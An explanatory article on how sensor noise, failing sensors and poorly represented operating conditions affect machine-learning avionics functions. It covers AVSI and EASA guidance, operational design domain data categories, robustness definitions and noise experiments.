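# Sensor noise, failing sensors and new operating conditions in machine-learning avionics

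## What is input variation in a learned avionics function?

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, such as those for navigation, flight displays and automatic flight control. Engineers have traditionally written avionics software from a detailed specification. In a machine-learning function, part of that software is a model, usually an artificial neural network, whose behaviour comes from example data. Its inputs are numbers from the aircraft's sensors, and the numbers it receives in flight will almost never match the examples exactly. Input variation is any difference between the inputs a model receives in flight and those its developers used to build and test it.

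Most of this variation is harmless. Developers train a model to handle inputs they did not collect, and a runway detector that worked only on its training photographs would be useless. Variation becomes a safety problem when it moves the output further than the aircraft can tolerate. *AFE 87* (2020), the final report of a machine-learning project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body in Texas, divides the causes into sensor noise, degraded or failed sensors, and operating conditions that the development data represent poorly.

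### From the outside world to the flight deck

One example of a learned avionics function uses a camera to locate the runway during an approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has used a similar visual landing guidance system, from work with the company Daedalean, as a test case for its guidance on machine learning. Light from the runway passes through the air and a lens to an image sensor, which turns the brightness at each point into a number. Preprocessing software crops the picture, shrinks it to the size the neural network accepts and rescales the brightness. The network might output the positions of the runway's four corners in the picture. Further software combines those positions with the runway's known size and the camera's mounting angle to calculate the aircraft's position, which a display or an autopilot uses.

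A plausible but invented example is a network that estimates airspeed. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and a static port measures the pressure of the undisturbed air around the aircraft. At low speeds the difference between the two is close to ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is airspeed, and a conventional air data computer applies a similar formula. The network takes both pressures as inputs, along with the wing's angle to the airflow, the aircraft's pitch, the engine thrust and the flap setting. Preprocessing converts the units, smooths the readings over a short window and aligns data from sensors that report at different rates.

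Variation can enter at any point on these paths. Fog changes the light before it reaches the camera, and a scratch on the lens changes the picture. Preprocessing can also introduce variation. AVSI lets the development team decide how to fill gaps in recorded data, for instance by interpolation, with a mean value or with a constant. If the software in the aircraft fills a gap differently, the model receives a pattern absent from its training, even though nothing unusual has happened to the air or the sensor.

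For this reason, assessing the model alone makes little sense. EASA groups one or more trained models with the processing immediately before and after them, and calls the group an AI/ML constituent, or ML constituent for short. NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) use "machine learnt component" for much the same thing in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, and count the supporting routines as part of the component.

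### Training, and what the data stand in for

Both examples would use supervised learning, in which every training input comes with the right answer, or label. For the camera, people or software mark the runway corners in each picture. For the airspeed network, each set of readings comes with a reference speed from more accurate test equipment. Write the model as f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training searches for weights that make the average error small:

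average loss = (1/N) × [L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N; w), y_N)]

Here N is the number of examples, y is the label of each example, and the loss function L measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The sum includes only the collected examples, so an input that nobody collected has no direct influence on the weights. The model's response to such an input is a by-product of fitting the collected examples.

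After training, the developers freeze the weights. AVSI concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to models that finish learning during development, and recommended that developers re-certify any retrained version before deploying it. Freezing the weights helps to narrow down the cause of an error in flight. If the hardware works, the same function runs in flight as in the tests, so a wrong output means either that the model gets familiar inputs wrong at some rate, which testing should have measured, or that the tests did not cover that kind of input.

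AVSI was more cautious than this, and doubted claims of repeatability even for fixed models because their internal states are so hard to understand. That worry looks overstated for a plain feedforward network, where information runs only from input to output, because the same input always gives the same output if the arithmetic is the same. It is harder to predict the output for an input that nobody has tried.

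Such predictions are easier with conventional software. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, developers trace code back to written requirements and look for code that has no matching requirement. An engineer can read the pressure formula and work out its result for a pressure that no aircraft has recorded. But no one can write down, in terms of pixel values, what a runway looks like in every light and weather. Written requirements can still cover things such as accuracy, acceptable error rate, response time and conditions of use, but the training examples supply the rest of the definition of "runway".

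AVSI judged that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, since it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the possible inputs. Agogino and colleagues add that for perception tasks, developers cannot readily trace general requirements to the data the way they would trace them to code. When training data serve as the specification, a gap in the data is also a gap in the specification, and it is harder to spot than a missing paragraph in a written document.

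Sources disagree somewhat about how much of the older approach still applies. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes requirements-driven certification as unsuitable for systems built from data. AVSI called the existing guidance necessary but insufficient. AVSI's milder view seems right, because a network still runs on ordinary code and chips, to which the existing standards apply.

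### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back from training and use to choose between candidate models and settings. They keep a separate test set to measure the performance of the model they choose.

In avionics, validation means showing that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification means showing that the product meets them. Suppose the camera function is required to locate the runway to within two metres in daylight. Verification can show that it does. During validation, someone should notice that the requirement does not cover a wet runway with the sun low behind it.

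Validation in the machine-learning sense can fall far short of validation in the avionics sense. If a team collects pictures only in summer and holds back a random fifth of them as the validation set, that set will contain no snow either. The model can do very well on it without anyone having established whether summer pictures are the right basis for this function, which is what an avionics engineer would call validation.

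AVSI warns its readers about the clash of terms, and in its proposed development process names the data sets training, test and verification.

| Use of the data | Usual name in machine learning | Name in the process of AVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights | Training set | Training set |
| Choosing between designs and settings | Validation set | No set of its own |
| Checking the trained model on unseen data | Test set | Test set |
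| Checking the executable code on the target hardware | Test set again | Verification set |

The terminology is inconsistent in places. In one step of the same process, developers feed "validation data" to the target hardware, but this must mean the verification set.

### Operating conditions and the severity of failure

US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. For a learned function, AVSI says these may include rain, icing, snow, dust, viewing angles and lighting changes, as well as sensor imperfections, sensor degradation and system failures. EASA also counts non-normal and emergency conditions as foreseeable, so the aircraft has to cope with a blocked pitot probe without producing a dangerous airspeed reading.

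The operational domain (OD) is the set of foreseeable conditions in which the whole aircraft system must work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of the OD that designers allocate to the ML constituent, described by parameters with permitted ranges. An ODD for the runway camera might specify paved runways, daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of distances from the threshold. EASA also wants the distribution of values within each range, and allows one range to depend on another, so the maximum distance could shrink as visibility falls. Some other part of the system, perhaps a second instrument, a pilot, or a monitor that rejects the image, must handle conditions inside the OD but outside the ODD.

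Aviation took the term ODD from self-driving cars, where developers build the description from driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the data instead. Practice is not settled, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format for both domains on the grounds that developers have no further guidance on how to define them.

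Developers must examine input variation more thoroughly when a wrong output could do more harm. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing civil aircraft systems, has five levels of rigor for development and checking, from A, the strictest, for failures with catastrophic effects, to E for failures with no effect on safety. Designers first assign a level to the function and then, allowing for backups and redundancy, to each piece of hardware or software that carries it out. A camera function that draws a box around the runway for a pilot who can already see it might get a low level. The same network would get a very high level if it steered an automatic landing with nobody to correct it, even though a smear on the lens would make it misplace the runway's corners in the same way in both cases.

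These levels put no failure rate on software. AVSI points out that safety assessments treat software qualitatively, on the assumption that careful enough development keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard. It found that in 2020 nobody had techniques to argue for equal confidence in a learned model. EASA drew a practical consequence in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning: at first it would accept supervised learning only in constituents with no item at level A or B. (The agency has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.)

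### The three causes in AFE 87

The project that produced this division had members from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab, Thales, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Matthew Carrico of Collins Aerospace led it, and AVSI released the report in June 2020. The members reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on assuring the safety of machine learning. AVSI presents the three causes in one sentence of its robustness chapter and doesn't support them with accident records or experiments, so they are best taken as the working judgement of people who build and certify aircraft.

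Sensor noise, the "minor" variation in that sentence, means small fluctuations from a sensor working within its specification, such as a slight flicker in a pressure reading. AVSI notes that mathematical methods for protecting a model against small hostile changes to its input apply equally well to noise.

Degraded or failed sensors cause "major" variation. A degraded sensor still responds to what it measures, but outside its specification. Examples in AVSI include a scratched lens, a sensor out of calibration and wear over time. A failed sensor no longer gives a useful measurement, as when a pressure reading freezes. AVSI treats sensor failure as one of the most common hazards in avionics, and warns that a safety monitor gives little protection if it cannot detect and mask such failures.

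New operating conditions are those that the training, verification or validation data represent poorly. Even when a working camera correctly records a snow-covered runway, the network may fail because its examples showed only bare tarmac. AVSI does not specify how large this kind of variation must be, or give a threshold between "minor" and "major". The categories depend on the cause of the difference, so a large numerical change does not by itself show which one applies.

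Sensor noise, failing sensors and new operating conditions are all unintentional. AVSI distinguishes them from inputs that someone alters deliberately to mislead the system. EASA gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object there. AVSI argues that this distinction matters little for robustness, which it defines broadly as the tolerance of a system's outputs to variations in its inputs. If a small change can upset a model, the model is unsafe whether an attacker or the weather caused the change.

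That holds for a guarantee covering every change up to a given size. It does not establish how likely a harmful change is, and AVSI concedes that carefully constructed attacks are unlikely to arise by chance. Knowing the cause of a change also lets engineers model a sensor's noise or degradation. They can use the model to limit the inputs they need to consider or to add realistic examples to the training data, although an attacker's changes may not fit the model.

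AVSI does not provide a test procedure for each class of variation. It recommends that certification authorities request evidence on robustness criteria, on whether the range of input data is sufficient, and on whether monitors work under both normal and robustness requirements. It does not specify how much noise to add, which sensor faults to simulate or how many unfamiliar conditions to try. To find out whether their recommended processes and objectives worked in practice, the members proposed follow-on work on two simple applications, one in which a model outputs a continuous quantity, as the airspeed network does, and one in which it assigns inputs to categories.

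## How do noise, sensor faults and new conditions differ in the data?

A pressure reading can be 10% too low for the aircraft's speed because of a leak in the tubing or because the air is unusually thin. A simple measurement model helps to separate the causes:

x = h(s) + n

Here s is the true state of the aircraft and its surroundings, h is the sensor's response to that state, n is noise and x is the reading. The ML constituent receives x and should produce the correct output, y. For the invented airspeed network, s includes the speed and density of the air, h turns them into a pressure difference, and y is the airspeed.

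### Changes to n, h and s

Suppose an aircraft flies at 70 metres per second near sea level on a 15 °C day. The formula ½ρV² gives a pressure difference of about 3,000 pascals, and noise scatters the readings around this value. If the typical scatter is 15 pascals, the calculated airspeed typically varies by less than 0.2 metres per second. Averaging 25 readings with independent errors cuts the scatter to 3 pascals, and the average is close to the correct value because the readings centre on it.

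A fault changes h. If a leak lets only 80% of the pressure difference reach the sensor, the readings cluster around 2,400 pascals and the formula gives about 63 metres per second. Averaging the readings makes this estimate steadier but doesn't correct it. In the extreme case, h no longer depends on s, as when a frozen sensor repeats one number for the rest of the flight. Other faults alter h differently, for instance by adding a constant or a slow drift.

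A new operating condition leaves h unchanged. It may change which states occur, as when an airline takes an aircraft developed in temperate countries to desert airports. The sensors report the new states correctly, but the network was trained on few or no examples of them.

A new condition can also change the correct output for a given reading. At the same static pressure, air is about 8% thinner at 40 °C than at 15 °C, so a pressure difference of 3,000 pascals corresponds to 73 metres per second instead of 70. Because the airspeed network has no temperature input, the answer it learned for these pressures is wrong at 40 °C, even though both readings are accurate and match its training examples exactly.

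The same s can have different correct outputs only if the developers left something that affects y out of s. What counts as a "new condition" therefore depends partly on which quantities they included.

The equation also stops at the sensor. A mistake in preprocessing can look like a fault in a sensor that works perfectly.

### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues classify data by its position relative to the ODD rather than by its cause. They are from Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames Research Center and a consultancy, and they developed the scheme from work on ARP6983, a joint American and European industry standard for machine learning in aviation.

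An operational design domain (ODD) can have three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters cover conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind, ice and dust. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters define whether the function must work only when everything is healthy, or also with worn parts, failed sensors or a damaged control surface. A sensor fault can therefore be a condition the model has to handle, if the developers include it in the ODD.

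Data then falls into these categories:

- **Nominal** data lies in the interior of the ODD and is correct.
- An **edge case** has exactly one parameter at the limit of its permitted range.
- A **corner case** has several parameters at their limits together. It is feasible if the function is meant to work there. If not, it is infeasible and counts as an outlier.
- An **outlier** lies outside the ODD.
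- An **inlier** lies inside the ODD because of a data-handling error, such as a wrong unit.
- **Novelty** lies inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if the developers had included at least one more parameter.

The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The same source treats the categories as disjoint and elsewhere refers to "two or more" parameters, so the definition must mean two or more. In much of machine learning, "inlier" means an ordinary, trustworthy data point, but here it means a bad point that looks ordinary.

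EASA adopted the same category names in its 2024 concept paper, but usage still varies somewhat. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which covers the detection of small drones, an edge case can be a particular relation between features of the scene, even when no single value is at its limit. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists "singularity" among the draft standard's types of non-nominal data, but it is not one of the six above.

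The number of corner cases, in which every parameter is at its upper or lower limit, doubles with each added parameter, from four with two parameters to 64 with six. Cappi and colleagues use six parameters to describe an aircraft's position and attitude during an approach, including a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of up to 10° either way. Someone has to decide which of the 64 corner cases an aircraft could really reach.

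### The take-off envelope

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the categories with an invented flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. An ML constituent handles take-off, and its ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach number is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train the model inside the constituent, so the model's ODD starts at sea level. Another part of the constituent must handle take-offs from airports below that.

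The category of a data point depends on whether it is judged against the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the constituent. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is infeasible for both, because no airport has a runway that high.

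Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers did not intend the function for cargo aircraft, it should reject these readings as outliers. If they did, the requirements are wrong and the upper limit should be higher, perhaps Mach 0.5. A simple range check, which compares each number with its permitted limits, would at least flag the problem.

#### A wrong altitude that looks right

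In the example of an inlier, an aircraft is at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.35, far outside the take-off envelope, but a scaling error turns the altitude into 2,000 feet. The altitude and Mach number are now both within their limits, so a range check accepts them. The original altitude would have failed the same check, which is a good reason to check the data both before and after preprocessing.

The consequences depend on when the error occurs. In flight, the model responds as if the aircraft were at 2,000 feet when it is at 20,000. In the training data, the error pairs the correct response for 20,000 feet with an altitude of 2,000 feet, and the model may later give that response to an aircraft that really is at 2,000 feet. Kaakai and colleagues describe the harm as a high-altitude control value appearing at low altitude. That better fits an error in the training data, although their diagram marks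 the point as data not used in training.

#### A missing temperature

In the example of novelty, an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet produces the response appropriate for Mach 0.225 at the same altitude. Both speeds are within the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues trace the error to air temperature, which the two-parameter envelope leaves out. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed is a lower Mach number on a warm day. Hot air can also reduce engine thrust, so altitude and Mach number alone may not determine the right response.

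The figures are illustrative. For temperature alone to lower the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225 at the same airspeed, the air would have to be at about 190 °C. Air 30 °C warmer than standard for that altitude would lower it to about 0.284. The error in a real aircraft would therefore be much smaller than in the example, though perhaps still large enough to matter near a performance limit.

A range check cannot catch this error, and neither can any other check that uses only altitude and Mach number, because an ordinary flight can produce exactly the same pair of values. Detecting the scaling error requires extra information, such as a second altitude source with its own processing. Detecting the warm day would require a thermometer, but once developers monitor temperature and set limits for it, temperature becomes an ODD parameter and the hot day no longer counts as novelty.

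Kaakai and colleagues make this argument when they warn that novelty may be undetectable in operation. It is convincing when the input is two numbers, but less so when it is a camera image. An image contains far more information than the ODD describes, so a monitor might flag a snowy runway as unusual even if nobody thought to include snow in the ODD. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably monitors do this.

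Missing parameters are probably not rare. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that operational conditions are extremely hard to define for complex real-world systems, or where the data already exists, and that the resulting operational design domain (ODD) is often incomplete.

### Proposed mitigations

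Kaakai and colleagues pair the categories with measures for development and for flight. Some flight measures switch to a backup function (failover). Others withhold a value from whatever would have used it (masking).

| Category | During development | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Show that performance carries over from training data to unseen data | Watch for weak regions and for drift in the inputs; replace values or switch to another function |
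| Edge case, feasible corner case | Create extra examples by data augmentation | Monitor extreme values; keep the aircraft inside its envelope; fail over |
| Outlier | Exclude from training; study in case the ODD should change | Filter, mask or replace the input; use sensor fault flags; detect out-of-distribution inputs; switch to another function |
| Inlier | Exclude from training through data selection and preprocessing | Cross-check against dissimilar or independent inputs |
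| Novelty | Identify missing ODD parameters; exclude from training | Monitor the output range; mask or replace the output; fail over |

The paper offers these only as examples and doesn't measure how well any of them works. The measures for novelty in flight are clearly the weakest. They act on the output, so they help only when the wrong answer is also implausible, and a take-off speed that is five knots too low would pass.

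It is therefore important to find inliers and novelties before the aircraft enters service. EASA asks developers to detect and remove inliers, and to detect and manage novelties, while they are still refining the model. At that stage, people can investigate an odd result and add a parameter to the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues expect some discoveries to come later from service data and to lead to new parameters or different limits.

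Routine data cleaning can make the search harder. EASA lists capping as one way to handle outliers, along with keeping them and sometimes removing them. Capping a reading of 20,000 feet at 15,000 would place it on the boundary of the take-off envelope, where it would look like a genuine edge case. EASA requires developers to check data quality after every transformation, but the capped value would pass a check that covers only ranges.

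### How the categories relate to the causes

AVSI defines its third cause by what the development data contains, while Kaakai and colleagues define their categories by what the ODD contains. The data and the ODD can differ greatly. For example, if a developer includes snow in the ODD but collects no images of it, a snowy runway would be a new condition under AVSI's definition but nominal under Kaakai and colleagues' scheme.

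Noise usually shifts a nominal point only slightly, so it stays nominal. Near a boundary, noise can change the point's category. For example, a 20-foot error can make an aircraft at 14,990 feet appear to be at 15,010 feet, outside the take-off envelope. An aircraft outside the envelope can also appear to be inside it, so designers need some margin between the limit of the check and the altitude at which the model becomes unreliable.

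New conditions fall into several categories. The fast cargo aircraft is an outlier, which a range check can find. The hot day is novelty, and checking altitude and Mach number cannot detect it. A thinly sampled region well inside the ODD is nominal, but Kaakai and colleagues expect the model to underperform there. Edge and corner cases can also be new conditions if the developers collected too few of them.

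Sensor faults are the hardest to classify because their category depends on how the ODD treats sensor health. Suppose an altimeter freezes as an aircraft takes off from a runway at 5,000 feet, so the model still receives 5,000 when the aircraft reaches 9,000. If the ODD has no parameter for sensor health, the reading is a novelty, because an extra parameter would have excluded it. If the ODD requires a healthy altimeter, the reading is an outlier, even though 5,000 feet is a permitted altitude. If the ODD allows for a frozen altimeter, the reading is among the conditions that the model must handle. It also resembles an inlier, but an inlier by definition requires an error in data management.

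An ODD rule that excludes faulty altimeters is useful only if there is a way to detect the fault, such as the sensor's own fault flag or a comparison with another instrument, because rewriting the ODD doesn't make the frozen reading any easier to detect.

Standard tests of a trained model would also miss this problem. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) distinguishes three properties to test. Generalisation is performance on inputs between the training points, stability is the response to small disturbances around those points, and robustness, in a narrower sense than usual, is the response near the boundary of the ODD. Stability corresponds fairly well to sensor noise, and the other two cover some new conditions. But a model could have all three properties and still give a dangerous answer if the altimeter froze at 5,000 feet, because that answer would be correct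 for an aircraft that was actually at 5,000 feet. Tests of the model alone don't check whether the reading matches the aircraft's real altitude.

#### Differences with no fault in flight

Some variation comes from a difference in h even when every sensor in the aircraft is healthy. EASA gives the example of using one camera for development and a different one in operation. Both cameras may meet their specifications but record colours or contrast differently. This difference is not a sensor fault, and it is only loosely a new operating condition, since the runway and the weather are the same. It is probably best to treat a change of sensor type as a reason to collect new data.

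The sensor may also have been faulty during development. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, point out that training data from faulty sensors can degrade a model's performance in operation. A network trained on data from a pressure sensor with a constant error may have learned to correct for it. If so, it will introduce an error when it later receives accurate readings.

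With images, even a carefully chosen parameter can fail to separate the causes. Cappi and colleagues describe weather by image properties such as contrast and brightness, so fog becomes low contrast. A smear on the lens also lowers contrast, so the parameter can have the same value whether fog has changed s or a smear has changed h. The same ambiguity appears in published lists. Kaakai and colleagues put blur and contrast among the environmental parameters, while EASA links them to the camera and mentions blur caused by vibration.

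The difference between fog and a smear on the camera matters less for a model that only needs to find the runway and can cope with low contrast from any source. It matters more for the response to a failure, because fog affects every camera that looks in the same direction and may clear within minutes, whereas a smear affects one camera and stays until someone cleans it.

### When does noise become degradation?

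The sensor's specification usually separates healthy sensors from degraded ones, and this division does not match the one between n and h. Suppose the specification allows a typical scatter of 20 pascals and wear increases the scatter from 15 to 45. The sensor is now degraded, although h has not changed because the readings still centre on the right value. Another sensor might read 10 pascals too high throughout its life, which is a small change in h, but still be healthy because the error is within its permitted offset.

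Permanent offsets of this kind are easy to mistake for noise because they vary from sensor to sensor and look random across a hundred aircraft. Within one aircraft, the offset is the same in every reading, so averaging does not remove it. If all the training data comes from one test aircraft, the network has seen only that aircraft's offset, and adding fresh random noise to each reading would not represent the rest of the fleet. A better simulation would choose an offset for each flight, keep it constant throughout, and then add random noise to each reading.

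The specification also doesn't show how much noise the model can tolerate, because engineers may have set the limit years earlier for a conventional air data computer. A network might go wrong while the sensor is still within its specification, or keep working well outside it. Developers need to find out which, and it makes sense to test with noise at the permitted limit as well as with the noise of a new sensor.

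### Should a tolerated fault be inside the ODD?

Foreseeable sensor failures belong in the aircraft's operational domain, but the model's own operational design domain (ODD) may or may not include them. If the ODD includes a fault, the developers must collect or simulate examples of it and show that the model performs acceptably. Otherwise, another function must recognise the fault and stop the model from using the reading.

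The choice to include a fault in the ODD should depend mainly on whether the remaining inputs contain enough information. If a pitot probe is blocked, the airspeed network might still make a rough estimate from its other inputs, such as thrust and flap setting. Including the fault could then be reasonable if the accuracy requirement allows it. A network whose only inputs are pitot and static pressure would have too little information left to estimate airspeed, and training it on blocked probes would train it to output typical speeds.

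For gradual faults, developers could compromise by training for slightly more sensor drift than maintenance should ever permit, while still requiring the aircraft to reject the sensor at the normal limit. This would extend the ODD beyond the operational domain, which both EASA and Kaakai and colleagues allow, though EASA treats such extensions as exceptional and limits them to one or a few parameters.

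### Icing

Ice is an environmental parameter (s) and a failed sensor is a health parameter (h), but icing can change both at once. It can add weight and roughness to the wings, which changes s, and block the pitot probe, which changes h. It can also block several probes together, which is a common-cause failure. Comparing similar probes may then miss the fault, because they all agree on the same wrong reading.

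An ODD that lists icing and sensor health separately can hide how often icing and sensor faults occur together. In an invented example, icing occurs on one flight in 100 and a blocked probe on one in 10,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one flight in a million, but if ice caused every blockage, they would coincide on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. EASA's provision for ranges that depend on other parameters can be used to record such a link once someone has identified it.

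The training data can have the same gap. Developers might record icing flights with working heated probes, then add simulated blockages to recordings made in clear air, so no flight in the data would have both ice and a blocked probe. From the clear-air examples, the airspeed network could learn to fall back on angle, thrust and flap setting when the pitot pressure is implausible. But ice on the wings adds drag and can reduce lift, so the same angle and thrust correspond to a different speed. The fallback would work in the simulated failures but could give the wrong airspeed in icing conditions, when the probe is most likely to be blocked.

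## How much sensor noise can a model tolerate?

How much noise the invented airspeed network can tolerate depends on the size of the input disturbance and the largest output change the aircraft can accept. AVSI bases its definitions of robustness on these two quantities.

### Definitions of robustness

A model that outputs a continuous quantity is a regression model. It is robust in AVSI's sense if

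|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here Δ is the disturbance to the input x, ε is the largest disturbance to consider and δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a list of changes as one number. One common norm is the largest change to any single input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A value of ε is meaningful only if the norm is stated, because the same disturbance can have different sizes under different norms. If 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01, the disturbance has size 0.01 under the largest-change norm and 1 under the Euclidean norm.

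For airspeed, the pressure formula gives ε once δ is known. A small pressure error changes the calculated speed by about 1/(ρV) metres per second per pascal, which is about 0.012 at 70 metres per second near sea level. If the aircraft can accept an airspeed error of 1 metre per second from noise, the pressure difference can be wrong by about 86 pascals at that speed, but only about 37 pascals at 30 metres per second. A network that has learned the formula well has roughly the same tolerance, but less wherever its output changes faster with pressure than the formula's does.

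AVSI also gives a version with a single constant:

|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that, for every input, a disturbance of size ε changes the output by at most Kε. K is the function's worst-case gain. The gains of functions applied in sequence multiply, so if preprocessing can double a disturbance and the network can triple it, the two together can make it at most six times as large.

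A classifier, which assigns a label to each input, is robust around an input x if f(x + Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that no disturbance Δ of size ε or less changes the label. No useful classifier is robust around every input, because any classifier that gives different labels has a boundary between them, and a tiny disturbance can change the label of an input right beside that boundary. Robustness therefore always refers to particular inputs, and AVSI warns that a classifier that is robust on one data set may not be robust on a slightly different one.

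A Lipschitz bound can give a size below which a disturbance cannot change an input's label. Most classifiers calculate a score for each label and choose the label with the highest score. Suppose the top score leads by 0.6 and no score can change by more than three times the size of the disturbance. A disturbance smaller than 0.1 then cannot change the label, because each score changes by less than 0.3 and the lead therefore shrinks by less than 0.6.

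### The cost of lower sensitivity

AVSI calls training a robust regression model "relatively trivial", because standard techniques can limit how steeply the output changes as the inputs change. That is true if robustness is the only aim, but AVSI also points out that a perfectly robust regression model would give the same output whatever its inputs.

Limiting K can make a network inaccurate at low airspeeds. The airspeed formula's curve gets steeper without limit as the speed approaches zero. Suppose developers limit K to 0.02 metres per second per pascal, which is less than the correct slope at all speeds below about 41 metres per second. A network that obeys this limit and is correct at 41 metres per second cannot output less than about 25 when the aircraft is flying at 20. Its output would be very steady, but it would overstate the airspeed, which is the dangerous error for an aircraft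 close to a stall.

Accuracy can also conflict with noise tolerance in classifiers. If two pictures 0.1 apart need different labels, an accurate classifier cannot keep both labels constant out to a distance of 0.05, because the picture halfway between them would need both labels. A distant runway may occupy only a few pixels, so a picture with a runway can be very close to one without.

AVSI reviewed two training methods that limit the harm from small disturbances. Both certify a training example if they can prove that the label stays constant around it, but neither is guaranteed to certify every example. The papers also give no useful guidance on choosing ε, which AVSI says is because the choice depends on the application.

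### Random noise and the worst case

AVSI's view that the source of variation is "largely irrelevant" holds for a guarantee that covers every disturbance up to ε, but that view is a poor guide to how much random noise a model can tolerate.

If a linear model averages 10,000 inputs and each input can change by up to σ, the output changes by at most σ, which happens when all the inputs change by σ in the same direction. If the noise is instead random and independent across inputs, with a standard deviation (typical size) of σ, the variances add, so the sum of the inputs has a standard deviation of √10,000 × σ, or 100σ. Dividing by 10,000 gives the output a standard deviation of σ/100, which is 100 times smaller than the worst-case change. Independent Gaussian noise would essentially never reach the worst case.

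For a linear model with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the comparison is

worst case = σ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

random spread = σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

With n equal weights, the ratio is √n. It falls to 1 if a single input carries all the weight, so a model that relies mainly on one pressure reading gets no such protection.

A similar result holds for many neural networks, even though they are not linear. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest disturbance that changes a label with the disturbance needed in a random direction. With d inputs, the random disturbance has to be roughly √d times as large in the Euclidean norm. They proved this for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat, and found that it also gave accurate estimates for several deep image networks. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis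 of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a ratio of at least 15 between the two.

The protection shrinks quickly when the disturbance is not completely random. Fawzi and colleagues also looked for the most harmful combination of m random directions. The ratio then falls to about √(d/m), so with 10,000 inputs and 100 directions it is 10 instead of 100.

Real sensor noise is often correlated, although it is not chosen to do harm. Suppose that every pair of the 10,000 inputs has a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because the pixels share a power supply. The output spread rises from 0.01σ with independent noise to about 0.1σ. With perfect correlation it is σ, the same as the worst case. A shift common to all inputs would not change the output of a model whose positive and negative weights cancel, so the effect depends on the model as well as the noise. The source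 of the noise determines the correlations, so it greatly affects how often the noise causes an error.

### Averaging over time

Averaging camera frames, like averaging pressure readings, reduces random noise but doesn't remove a constant offset. Suppose the noise in a pixel has a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels and the pixel also reads 2 levels too high. The typical error after averaging m frames is √(2² + 8²/m). That is 8.2 levels for one frame, 2.8 for 16 frames and 2.2 for 64, and adding more frames can't bring it below 2.

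Averaging frames reduces noise less when the noise is correlated over time. If the correlation is 0.9 between successive frames and fades steadily over longer gaps, averaging 100 frames reduces the noise only about as much as averaging six independent frames would.

The aircraft also moves while the camera collects the frames. At 70 metres per second and 25 frames per second, it covers nearly 70 metres in 25 frames. Without a correction for this motion, the average gives a position roughly 35 metres behind the aircraft.

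### Experiments with noise

#### A virtual sensor for airflow angles

A virtual sensor is software that estimates a quantity from other measurements. *Sensitivity Analysis of a Neural Network based Avionic System* (Brandl, Battipede and colleagues, 2018) studies one called Smart-ADAHRS, which uses accelerations, rotation rates, air pressure and satellite navigation to estimate the angles at which the air meets an aircraft. A linear calculation gives a first estimate, and a small neural network corrects it.

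To measure the noise rather than assume it, the team recorded stationary sensors 20 times a second for two hours, then fitted a statistical model in which each noise value depends on the previous ten. The model preserved much of the noise's correlation over time. They did the same with recordings from flight tests in January 2015.

The random part of the noise was 40 decibels stronger in the aircraft than on the bench, which is 10,000 times the power, or about 100 times the amplitude. Recordings made in the aircraft on the ground also had a peak between 1 and 2 hertz in acceleration and rotation on all three axes. Brandl and colleagues thought this peak might come from the structure vibrating with the engine or propeller. Noise on the vertical accelerometer changed with the phase of flight.

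Brandl and colleagues then ran 36 simulations, half with bench noise and half with aircraft noise. The errors in the estimated angles were more spread out with bench noise than with ideal signals, and more spread out still with aircraft noise. They judged the system robust but gave no figures for the spread. The runs also included simulated sensor failures, which makes the effect of noise harder to isolate. The network was trained and tested in the same simulator.

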